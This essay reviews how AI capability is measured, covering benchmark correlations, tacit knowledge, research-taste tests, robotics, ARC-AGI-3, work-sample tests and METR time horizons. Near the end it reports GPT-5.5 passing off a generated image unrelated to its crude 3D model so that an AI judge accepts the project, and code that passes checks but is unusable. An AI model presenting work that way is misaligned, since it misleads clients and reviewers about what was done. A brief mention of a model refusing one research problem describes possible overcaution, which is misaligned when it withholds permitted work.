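That does not show the true partial correlations are zero. With 23 models, an observed correlation of .60 is compatible with a true value from about .25 to .81, and partial correlations are even less certain. With so many variables held constant, a partial correlation would have to reach about .5 to be significant even if it were the only one tested, and dozens were tested. Some of the estimates were still large, especially the one between HellaSwag and TRIP.

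The choice of controls could also bias the results in either direction. If one developer trained all its models on unusually good everyday dialogue, controlling for model family would remove a real difference in common sense. But the science and mathematics questions are so hard that the smallest models were probably guessing at many of them, which makes their scores a poor measure of general capability. Some of the effect of general capability may therefore remain in the partial correlations.

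A second analysis was more favorable to the benchmarks. Gevers and Daelemans predicted the scores of each family's models from the results of the other five families. For accuracy on False Beliefs, predictions based only on size and the control benchmarks were worse than guessing the average for every model (R² = −.28). Adding the common-sense scores raised R² to .48, and for TRIP it raised R² from .04 to .45. These large gains are compatible with the partial correlations, because this analysis can't hold the family constant when it predicts for a new one. Because there were only six families, Gevers and Daelemans treat the figures as descriptive.

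The revised benchmarks predicted the other tasks no better than the originals did. Most ranked the models in nearly the same order as the originals, as would happen if the faulty questions had hurt or helped every model about equally. The exception was WinoWhat, a reworded WinoGrande, which ranked the models differently and predicted False Beliefs much less well (.35, against .88 for WinoGrande). Contrary to expectation, benchmarks overall correlated less with tasks from their own area, such as social or physical reasoning, than with tasks from other areas.

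Some of the failures to predict may be due to small tests. On a test of 31 questions, like CEI, a model that would get 60% right in the long run can easily score anywhere from 43% to 77%, and no benchmark can predict this random variation. Small tests can't be the whole explanation, because the common-sense scores predicted Presupposition only modestly even though it had the most questions. The models date from 2022 to 2024 and are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the pattern may have changed. Running all 23 models cost only $65, so repeating the study with newer ones would be cheap.

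A more basic limitation is that the eight tasks are also sets of short questions with an answer key, so the study only tests whether some academic problems predict others. Real work differs from a common-sense benchmark much more than TRIP does, so the benchmark probably predicts it less well, though the study can't confirm that.

### The general factor in AI models

Controlling for general capability has such a large effect because models differ so much in it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis that became public in February 2026, summarises earlier attempts to measure general capability. In a 2023 study of 29 models, scores on different tasks correlated at .56 on average. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found an average correlation of .73 among 591 models, and a single factor, the machine counterpart of Spearman's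 *g*, accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores.

A general factor in benchmark scores does not show that the models have anything like human general intelligence. A company with a large budget can use more computing power, better data and better engineers, which improve its models at almost everything. That alone would produce a general factor. The factor would then predict performance on new tasks as long as developers improved everything together, but not if they began to concentrate on what the benchmarks test.

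Kearns suspected that the factor mostly reflected model size. The thesis analyses 4,395 models on 19 kinds of puzzle, from following a shuffled set of objects to detecting sarcasm. Scores on the puzzles correlated at .64 on average. After Kearns controlled for size, the average was still .48, so size explains only part of the correlation.

Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which influence the scores. An ordinary factor analysis had found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation. In the new model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns takes this as a sign that the dominant factor was a proxy for size.

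The thesis's own results make this doubtful. The new model also converts scores to a different scale, because they level off near 100% and near the score for random guessing. When Kearns changed the scale but left size out, the factors had almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). The new scale therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The separate factors could also correlate with one another, as broad abilities do in people, so there could still be a general factor above them.

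Kearns also predicted how the best fifth of the models would do on each puzzle, using all the models' scores on the other 18. The new method had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method. Chance could easily explain that difference (p = .64), and a single puzzle accounts for about 70% of it. Predicting from scores on the other puzzles worked far better than predicting from model size alone, which had an error of 3.56.

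This is good evidence that benchmark scores can predict performance on a task outside the benchmark, at least when that task is another multiple-choice puzzle from the same collection. The evidence is weaker than it would be with 4,395 distinct models, because public leaderboards contain many near-copies of the same model. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 to 591 partly for this reason.

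### Labels and formats

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with one another. The result held for models from before and after October 2024. This is what we would expect if general capability accounts for most of the differences between models, since it should then matter little whether a benchmark is labelled a test of reasoning or of knowledge.

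This doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a model. People's scores on vocabulary tests and pattern puzzles also correlate, yet psychologists can still distinguish the two abilities after controlling for the general factor, *g*. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this factor first, so they could have missed a smaller, separate reasoning ability.

They also found that, among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, a shared scoring format predicted similar results about twice as strongly as a shared subject. The Rainbow Project's tests of students raised a similar suspicion that separate factors might reflect test formats rather than abilities.

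A benchmark can also measure something other than what it is meant to measure. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Across the 53 models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model, so a company could report progress against bias when its model has only become better at reasoning.

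### Scoring AI on a map of human abilities

A different approach starts from a theory of what the abilities are. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already relies on such a theory and should state it.

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined artificial general intelligence in *A Definition of AGI* as matching the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult's mind. For the range, they relied on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from decades of test results. The paper divides the mind into ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

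A profile like this shows weaknesses that an average over popular benchmarks would hide. The total score is less useful because the equal weights are arbitrary. A system that forgets everything from one day to the next loses only 10 points, though it could be useless in a job that requires remembering last week's conversations.

This grouping of abilities may also not fit AI models, because psychologists based it on how scores correlate in people. Ilić and Gignac tried to sort benchmark tasks into abilities from the same theory, and Kearns reports that they could not get an acceptable fit. Their tasks did not cover all ten abilities, so the result isn't decisive, but it is a reason to check the grouping before relying on it.

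The definition also leaves out most of what Sternberg means by practical intelligence. Its list of abilities comes from tests with set questions, so it doesn't cover noticing that two employees have quarrelled or persuading them to make peace. It also excludes physical skill. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) find a similar gap in benchmarks generally, which they describe as heavily skewed towards abilities that AI has already mastered. Abilities that benchmarks largely don't measure include lifelong learning, emotional intelligence and social reasoning.

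Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), would add tests of people on the same tasks and an independent audit of the results. Both would make the comparison with people fairer. But the medical graduate and the model also took the same exam, and their equal scores did not mean they would do equally well with patients.

### Replacing intelligence with generality

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that researchers should stop trying to measure intelligence in AI. They say intelligence benchmarks fail to predict which models people prefer or which do better on practical tasks. Their evidence is two charts. One compares models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, with their standing on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The other shows scores on three more ordinary benchmarks, including one for extracting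 information from text.

Dhar and colleagues point out that a model with a higher ARC-AGI score is not necessarily better on LMArena, but that would be true of any correlation below 1. Even at a correlation of .80, about one pair of models in five would be in the opposite order on the second test. The researchers call the correlation limited but give no coefficient, so a reader can't tell whether it is .2 or .8. LMArena's votes are also a questionable standard, because people may prefer an answer for its confidence or friendliness. Gevers and Daelemans's results support the suspicion that a score on one benchmark is a poor guide to other tasks better than Dhar and colleagues' charts do.

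Their alternative is to measure generality, which they define as a model's average performance over a wide range of tasks. They argue that testing *n* tasks instead of one reduces the error of the estimate by a factor of √*n*. The basic idea is sound, but their final formula wrongly implies that the error keeps shrinking as the number of questions per task grows. Suppose a model's true scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points. After 25 tasks, its average has a standard error of 20/√25 = 4 points, even with a million questions on each task. Their proof includes a term for this error in an earlier step but omits it from the last one.

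A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the tasks are a random sample of all the tasks that matter. Nobody has a list of all those tasks to sample from, and most benchmarks consist of set questions. A company that wants to know whether a model would notice why a report is late learns little more from the hundredth such benchmark than from the tenth.

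## Whether AI systems learn what people know but do not write down

A manager who works out why a report is late uses a lot of knowledge that nobody has written down, while AI systems learn mostly from what people write. This has turned out to be a smaller obstacle, at least for some kinds of unwritten knowledge, than it seemed for decades, when it looked like a reason machines could never do such work. AI systems now do well on tests about handling people and at choosing experiments, and they are improving quickly at physical tasks. There is much less evidence that they can get to know a particular workplace as a new employee does over several months.

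### Polanyi's paradox

A conventional computer program follows rules that a programmer has written. That works for a payroll, because an accountant can state how to calculate everyone's pay. It doesn't work for breaking an egg on the edge of a bowl, recognising a bird from a glimpse, writing a persuasive paragraph or thinking of a hypothesis, because people who do these things well can't say exactly how. The economist Autor (2014) used these examples in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* and named the problem after Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. He concluded that it was still immensely difficult to replace people in tasks that require adaptability, common sense and creativity.

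Autor also described the way round the problem, which is to have machines infer the rules from examples. A company that wants software to recognise rude emails, for instance, can collect thousands of emails that people have labelled rude or polite. The model starts with arbitrary numbers and predicts the label of each email. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the model's output for that email closer to the label people gave it. Nobody has to define rudeness, and the finished model doesn't provide a good definition either, because whatever rule it follows is spread over millions of numbers.

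This answers the argument in its original form, but only if the examples contain some trace of the knowledge. Unwritten knowledge varies a great deal in this respect:

- **Lessons that people could write down but haven't.** The company commander with the micromanaging superior could explain what he had learned once somebody asked. People reveal many such lessons indirectly, in stories, complaints and advice to strangers, so a model trained on text may pick them up even if no one has stated them as rules.
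- **Skills that words can't convey.** No description of riding a bicycle will keep a beginner upright. Text contains little of such skills, though videos and recordings of movement contain more.
- **Local knowledge.** In one office, a late report may nearly always mean that the finance department has changed its template again. Only the people there know this, and it may have become true after the developer finished training the model.

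### Advice about difficult colleagues

Situational judgment tests are a natural way to look for lessons like the commander's. In 2023 Borchert and colleagues gave ChatGPT a practice version of the test Britain then used to help assign new doctors to their first posts. ChatGPT scored 76% but got full marks on only 9% of the questions. In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (2024), Mittelstädt and colleagues gave a test of social competence to five chatbots and 276 people. Three of the chatbots (Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and You.com's assistant) did significantly better than the people at picking suitable responses.

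These chatbots are now several generations old, and newer ones would probably score higher, but it is harder to tell what the scores mean. Medical regulators publish guidance on how doctors should behave, and many books give advice on dealing with difficult colleagues. A model that has learned from this material can recognise the approved answer, much as a student recognises an exam question seen before. To some extent the same is true of the human candidates, who also read the guidance, but they have usually worked with difficult colleagues too.

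The scoring also favours conventional answers, because the standard is often the average of experts' ratings. Suppose ten experts rate a response 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 8. The average is 7, so a model that answers 7 gets a perfect score and beats seven of the ten experts. Language models learn from the writing of millions of people, which should make them good at estimating a typical opinion. That ability is useful in an adviser, but it could let a model outscore most experts without having better judgment than any of them.

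Pairs of scenarios, like Li and colleagues' scenarios about the car wash, would help separate judgment from familiarity. Management books commonly recommend keeping a micromanager well informed. The commander had watched this fail, because his superior answered every briefing with more questions. A tester could describe two superiors who differ only in how they react to briefings, and check whether the model's advice changes. Even this would measure only lessons that somebody has by now written down, since the tester had to know them to write the test.

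### Choosing experiments

"Research taste" is a sense of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. Much of it is hard to explain, and students tend to learn it by working with people who have it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of it, the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from the results when someone else has set the problem.

Human experts and AI models worked on eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing training data for a language model. The person or model being tested described each experiment in words. A separate AI agent, the same one in every run, then wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the result. Every run was limited to 40 hours of computing on a single H100 (a powerful AI chip) and 120 hours in total. Differences in programming skill or equipment therefore can't explain why one did better than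 another. The experts were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

Jaffe and Sherburn scored each model by how much computing it needed to reach the same result as an expert. If the expert took 20 hours of chip time and the model took 10, the model was twice as efficient. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost an average of $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

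Only about three of the 24 experts worked on each problem, so the model beat the best of about three people, not the best of 24. On the other hand, the model's figure is an average over six runs per problem, while each expert figure comes from the single best attempt. Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight problems, but excluding that problem for everyone hardly changed the result.

The transcripts suggest that a model can match experts at choosing experiments while doing it rather differently. The strongest experts began by repeating an experiment to see how much the result varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, whose estimated efficiency was 1.7 times the experts' (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 3.81), rarely repeated anything. Statistics textbooks warn against this, so the model was presumably trained on the advice but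 didn't follow it.

The results also depend on quick, clear feedback. Researchers usually have to work out how to measure progress, but in TasteVal they could see a score for each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had also seen their scores, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with people who had to work without scores.

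Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 submissions from the models, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. But none of the experts' submissions did either, and 72% of them combined existing methods, so the lack of inventions doesn't distinguish the models from people. Perhaps 40 hours of computing is too little for anyone to invent something.

Models do less well when they have to judge which research is worth doing. In August 2026 Anthropic published TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had chosen the better proposal in each pair. Anthropic estimated that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' ideas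 with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers published in 2026 in four areas of computing. The models came closer to people in the general directions they proposed than in their concrete approaches. The difference may come from the scoring, which rewarded proposals for resembling what researchers went on to do. A method that was better than anything the researchers tried would get no credit.

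### Physical skill

Polanyi noted that physics provides a rule for how sharply a cyclist must turn to stay upright, given the bicycle's speed and how far the rider is leaning. No one learns to ride from this rule because a rider can't do the calculation in time, but a computer can do it hundreds of times a second. So programmers might be able to use code to give a machine some skills that words can't convey to a person.

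Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes an experiment that comes close to testing this. The company gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints and two three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten scored attempts in new rooms with different lighting and layout, starting each time from the same files.

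OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, or fitting a part onto a cart, and it succeeded in 31 of 70 attempts at the other seven tasks. All the models together got five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

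On the piano and the abacus, the main difficulty is working out which key to press or bead to move, and the movement itself is simple. To load laundry, the robot has to handle cloth that folds and slips as it moves. Most adults can do this without thinking and would struggle to explain how, so the pattern is roughly what Polanyi would have expected. But the pattern may not last. The robotics company XDOF tests models 30 times on each of 16 tasks, using real two-armed robots. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

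Language models have even overtaken systems built specifically to control robots, and hold the first two places in Playground's ranking of robot controllers, *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). On the five benchmarks Playground has followed longest, the best controller now succeeds at least four times in five on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. Playground notes that robots are still slow and that most tasks with real robots remain unsolved. But if text can't convey physical skill, it is surprising that general models do better than specialised ones at all. Either text and images contain more of that skill than people assumed, or a model that reasons well can make up for missing skill by planning, looking at the result and correcting itself.

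### Learning an unfamiliar game

Knowledge of a particular workplace can't be in the training data, so a model has to learn it after training. The best-known test of learning something new is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, such as keys or green lights. The first level is easy and shows how the game works, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

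A player who tries everything will eventually win many games, so the score depends on the number of moves. The standard for each level is the median number of moves that human players needed. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the scoring squares a player's efficiency relative to that standard. If people typically need 20 moves and a model needs 40, the model is half as efficient and gets about 25% for that level.

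ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, stresses that people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study in which 458 members of the public played unfamiliar games at a test centre in San Francisco. On the 25 games with published results, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded, so most attempts failed.

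In March 2026 every leading AI model scored below 1%. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. These scores depend heavily on what a model can retain during a game. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. Another setup preserves that reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. The table combines results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

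| Model | Keeps only its notes | Keeps its reasoning between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup, with 81.2%.

OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to compare models fairly. Both positions are reasonable, but the second column seems more relevant for a comparison with people, because human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

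ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. The model worked out the rules of each game and wrote them down in its own shorthand. It turned experience into explicit rules it could apply, which is the opposite of what Polanyi described.

Developers may have trained their models on large numbers of invented games. ARC Prize suspects that something similar happened with its earlier puzzles. In one case, Gemini 3 used the correct code for the puzzle colours without being given it. The foundation keeps the games for official scoring private, so the models can't have memorised them, but practice on other games could still help. Experienced gamers have the same advantage. The more serious doubt is whether being quick to learn a small, self-contained game helps with learning how an office works.

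### Learning on the job

After a developer finishes training a model, the numbers inside it usually stay fixed. The model can use what is in the current conversation and can read notes from earlier ones, but it doesn't otherwise learn from them.

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, published in June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that language models' inability to learn from practice as people do was a fundamental weakness. Patel wrote that people are useful at work largely because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. Patel compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. When the student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes notes for the next student, who reads them and tries to play. Nobody would learn the instrument this way, however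 good the notes became.

The robot test was very similar. A model practised, left notes and code, and then started afresh ten times with only those files. GPT-6.2 Astra played the toy piano perfectly every time. But a toy piano is much easier to play than a saxophone, and the same method failed with the laundry. The gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 setups also gives Patel's argument some support, since models do much worse when they can keep only their notes.

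The difference between notes and experience may matter less in an office than in a music lesson, because much of what an experienced employee knows can be put into words, such as who really approves expenses or which client hates phone calls. Among people, years in a job barely predict performance, while tests of job knowledge predict it fairly well. If a model could acquire that knowledge by reading two years of a company's messages in an afternoon, it would not need two years of experience there. A developer could also train a new version of the model on what thousands of copies had learned in different companies, which would help with lessons that apply everywhere but not with purely local ones.

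A model may also lack local knowledge simply because nobody gives it access. An employee who attended no meetings and received every task by email would not know that two colleagues had quarrelled. Missing a fact like this therefore does not show that a model is unable to learn it.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but in November Patel announced a change of mind, and now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress is good evidence that AI can advance much faster than people expect, and AI systems that do AI research might find a way for models to keep learning. But in mathematics the problem comes fully stated and a computer can check the answer, so the proofs themselves don't resolve the objection about the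 saxophone.

TasteVal gives somewhat more direct evidence, because its runs could last five days and the models had to learn from their own results. Only 21% of runs by GPT-5, a model from 2025, still improved after 30 hours of computing, compared with 43% of runs by Claude Fable 5.1. Models are therefore getting better at using what they have just learned, at least over a period of days.

An employer could test whether that extends to months by giving a model the same access to an office's meetings and messages as a new employee. After six months, the employer would give the same set of ordinary problems from that office to both of them, to a second copy of the model that had just arrived, and to a person in their first week. If experience had improved the first copy as much as it had improved the employee, Patel's original objection would be mostly answered.

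## AI systems tested on samples of real work

A work-sample test, such as giving a mechanic a car with faulty brakes to repair, needs no theory about which mental abilities the job requires. Since 2025, several groups have tested AI systems in much the same way, using tasks from professional work. In the first results, from autumn 2025, the best AI system matched or beat professionals on nearly half the tasks in one test, but on only 2.5% of those in another. Scores on both have risen a great deal since then, but somebody still has to find the problem, write it down and usually collect the information needed to solve it before the system gets the task.

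### Office tasks and freelance projects

OpenAI's test GDPval is based on work that people do mainly on a computer. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own jobs (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Each task consists of a request, usually some files, and the product the professional made in response. In one task, an account manager at a medical-equipment maker has to use a price list to prepare a quote for a possible client. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

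For 220 of the tasks, other people in the same occupation compared the professional's product with an AI system's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The usual score is the share of comparisons in which the AI product is at least as good. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, with 47.6%. According to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. Its products won 60% of the comparisons and tied 14%.

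The graders may sometimes have guessed which product came from a machine, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. They also agreed only 71% of the time. Some of the disagreement is carelessness or noise, but two competent people can also reasonably prefer different products on tasks like these.

More recent scores come from GDPval-AA, an outside version of GDPval that compares models with one another. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a mid-2026 news item, gives Claude Opus 5 a rating of 1861 on the second edition, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5. On this scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. In the first edition, an AI model judged the work and no human work was included, so its ratings can't show how far models have overtaken professionals.

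The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI systems on 240 whole freelance projects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Freelancers on the website Upwork had already completed most of them for clients. One is a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover that the client supplied. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633.

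Three evaluators compare each AI product with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as equally good work. In the first round the best system, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported success rates for three newer models: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

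The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a score of 16.1% for Fable 5. US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese news outlet 新智元. Failing all 22 remaining projects would have lowered the model's score only to 14.6%.

The improvement is partly due to better working conditions. In the first round each system had an hour and few of the right programs. By July it had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised its work as a demanding client would. But the models clearly matter too, since Fable 5 did almost twice as well as Opus 4.8 in the same round. (Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others $50, because it costs more to run.)

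Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. When nearly every project fails, though, evaluators can agree this often by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would agree about 94% of the time (.97² + .03² = .94).

### Why the scores were so far apart

In February 2026 the best scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham point out that both tests supply everything the worker needs and that neither allows questions or feedback. The difference in scores must therefore come mostly from what the worker has to produce.

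Each GDPval task is a defined piece of office work, typically a text, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. A freelance project is a complete commission that may include drawings, video and a 3D model, all of which have to work and match one another. One serious flaw is enough for a client to reject the whole project. In the first round, evaluators found 46% of the AI products poor in quality and 36% incomplete, and 18% had corrupt files. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of the eight minutes requested, and other failures included a house whose appearance changed between views.

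The choice of projects also made the Remote Labor Index harder for AI systems. The researchers kept only work that evaluators could inspect in a web browser. This excluded back-end programming, which AI systems do well, and favoured images, sound and 3D design, where they were much weaker. The 2.5% was therefore a poor estimate of how much of all remote work AI could do.

The time a task takes people predicts AI performance less well than one would expect. Models did worse on longer tasks in GDPval, but on the Remote Labor Index their success rate stayed level or rose slightly with the time the freelancer had needed. Current models can't reliably transcribe a short piece of music, which a musician can do quickly, yet they finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

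Background information affects the scores, although it does not explain the gap between the two tests. Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find a figure or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests and had trouble identifying the information it needed. Of the GDPval experiments, this one is the closest to ordinary office work. It doesn't show that a person would have done better with the same requests, because the human work used for comparison came from the professionals who had written the tasks and knew exactly what they wanted.

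Another test, APEX-Agents, uses tasks from investment banking, consulting and law, and makes the AI system find the relevant documents among files about other clients and projects. The best model scored 30% in February 2026. The irrelevant files can't fully explain this low score, because the designers had also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

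Suppose a model has the following results.

| Time the task takes a person | Tasks the model completes |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 out of 10 |
| 1 hour | 7 out of 10 |
| 4 hours | 5 out of 10 |
| 16 hours | 2 out of 10 |

The model's time horizon is four hours. With real data, METR fits a smooth curve because the results are never this regular. The model may take ten minutes to finish a task that takes a person four hours, so the figure does not show how long the model can keep working. An employer could not safely leave it with four-hour tasks, since it fails half of them. Someone who needs it to succeed four times in five could give it only tasks of up to about half an hour.

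The horizon has grown quickly. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) puts GPT-2, from 2019, at two seconds and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, at about two hours. The podcast AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) discusses an estimate of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time at about 196 days over the whole period and 131 days since 2023.

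In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with less than fourfold at a doubling time of 196 days. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days for a person.

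The individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had few tasks that the model couldn't do, and for many of the longest tasks METR had estimated the human time rather than measured it. In January Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March that already seemed much too low. The 27 hours in November is close to the January guess, but METR had changed the tasks by then, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

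A model's time horizon also depends on whom METR times. An expert who is new to a program may need ten hours for a repair that its usual programmer makes in one. If a model makes this repair, it has matched ten hours of the newcomer's work, but it would save only one hour for an employer who already has the usual programmer.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people share the graph of these horizons as evidence that AI may soon replace much of the workforce, although the graph is based on software tasks. Results from the Remote Labor Index support this complaint. A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for the model, and the longer freelance projects in the index weren't harder. The Center for AI Safety therefore doesn't report a time horizon for the index.

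METR's November tests also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A computer can mark a proof or a program, but it can't mark this kind of work. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may not last.

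### Automatic scoring and human review

Most tests of programming count a task as done if the code passes automatic checks. In August 2025 METR compared this kind of scoring with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the checks on 38% of the tasks, but human reviewers found that none of its code was fit to use without more work.

The earlier test covered only 18 tasks, and the model it used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was already several months old. In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison using SWE-bench, a popular benchmark of repairs to open-source programs. This time the reviewers were people who maintain such programs. They rejected about half of the AI-written repairs that had passed the automatic checks, mostly because the code was poor or ignored the project's conventions. METR also had them review human-written repairs that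 the projects had accepted. After METR adjusted for how many of these the reviewers rejected, there was still a gap between how often the AI-written repairs passed the checks and how often the reviewers accepted them.

A project's conventions are a good example of local knowledge. Programmers learn many of them from the existing code and from colleagues' comments, and automatic checks usually don't test for them. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because they had no chance to revise their code in response to comments, as a new employee would.

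The Center for AI Safety found a similar gap when it tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. The center adjusted the judge until the judge's acceptance rate for four earlier systems matched the human rate, then used it on newer models.

| Projects accepted by | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
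| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

GPT-5.5's work on one task shows how a judge can go wrong. A client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model and used an image generator to make a good-looking picture unrelated to the model. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this, and AI systems are still weak at operating 3D software.

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress. However, a high rate of agreement with people would not make its success rates reliable. If it accepted the 15 GPT-5.5 projects that people accepted and 28 that they rejected, it would agree with people on 212 of 240 projects (88%), but its success rate would be almost three times the true one. GDPval's automatic grader agrees with human experts 66% of the time, only five points less than the experts agree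 with one another, but this figure doesn't show whether its errors favour the AI.

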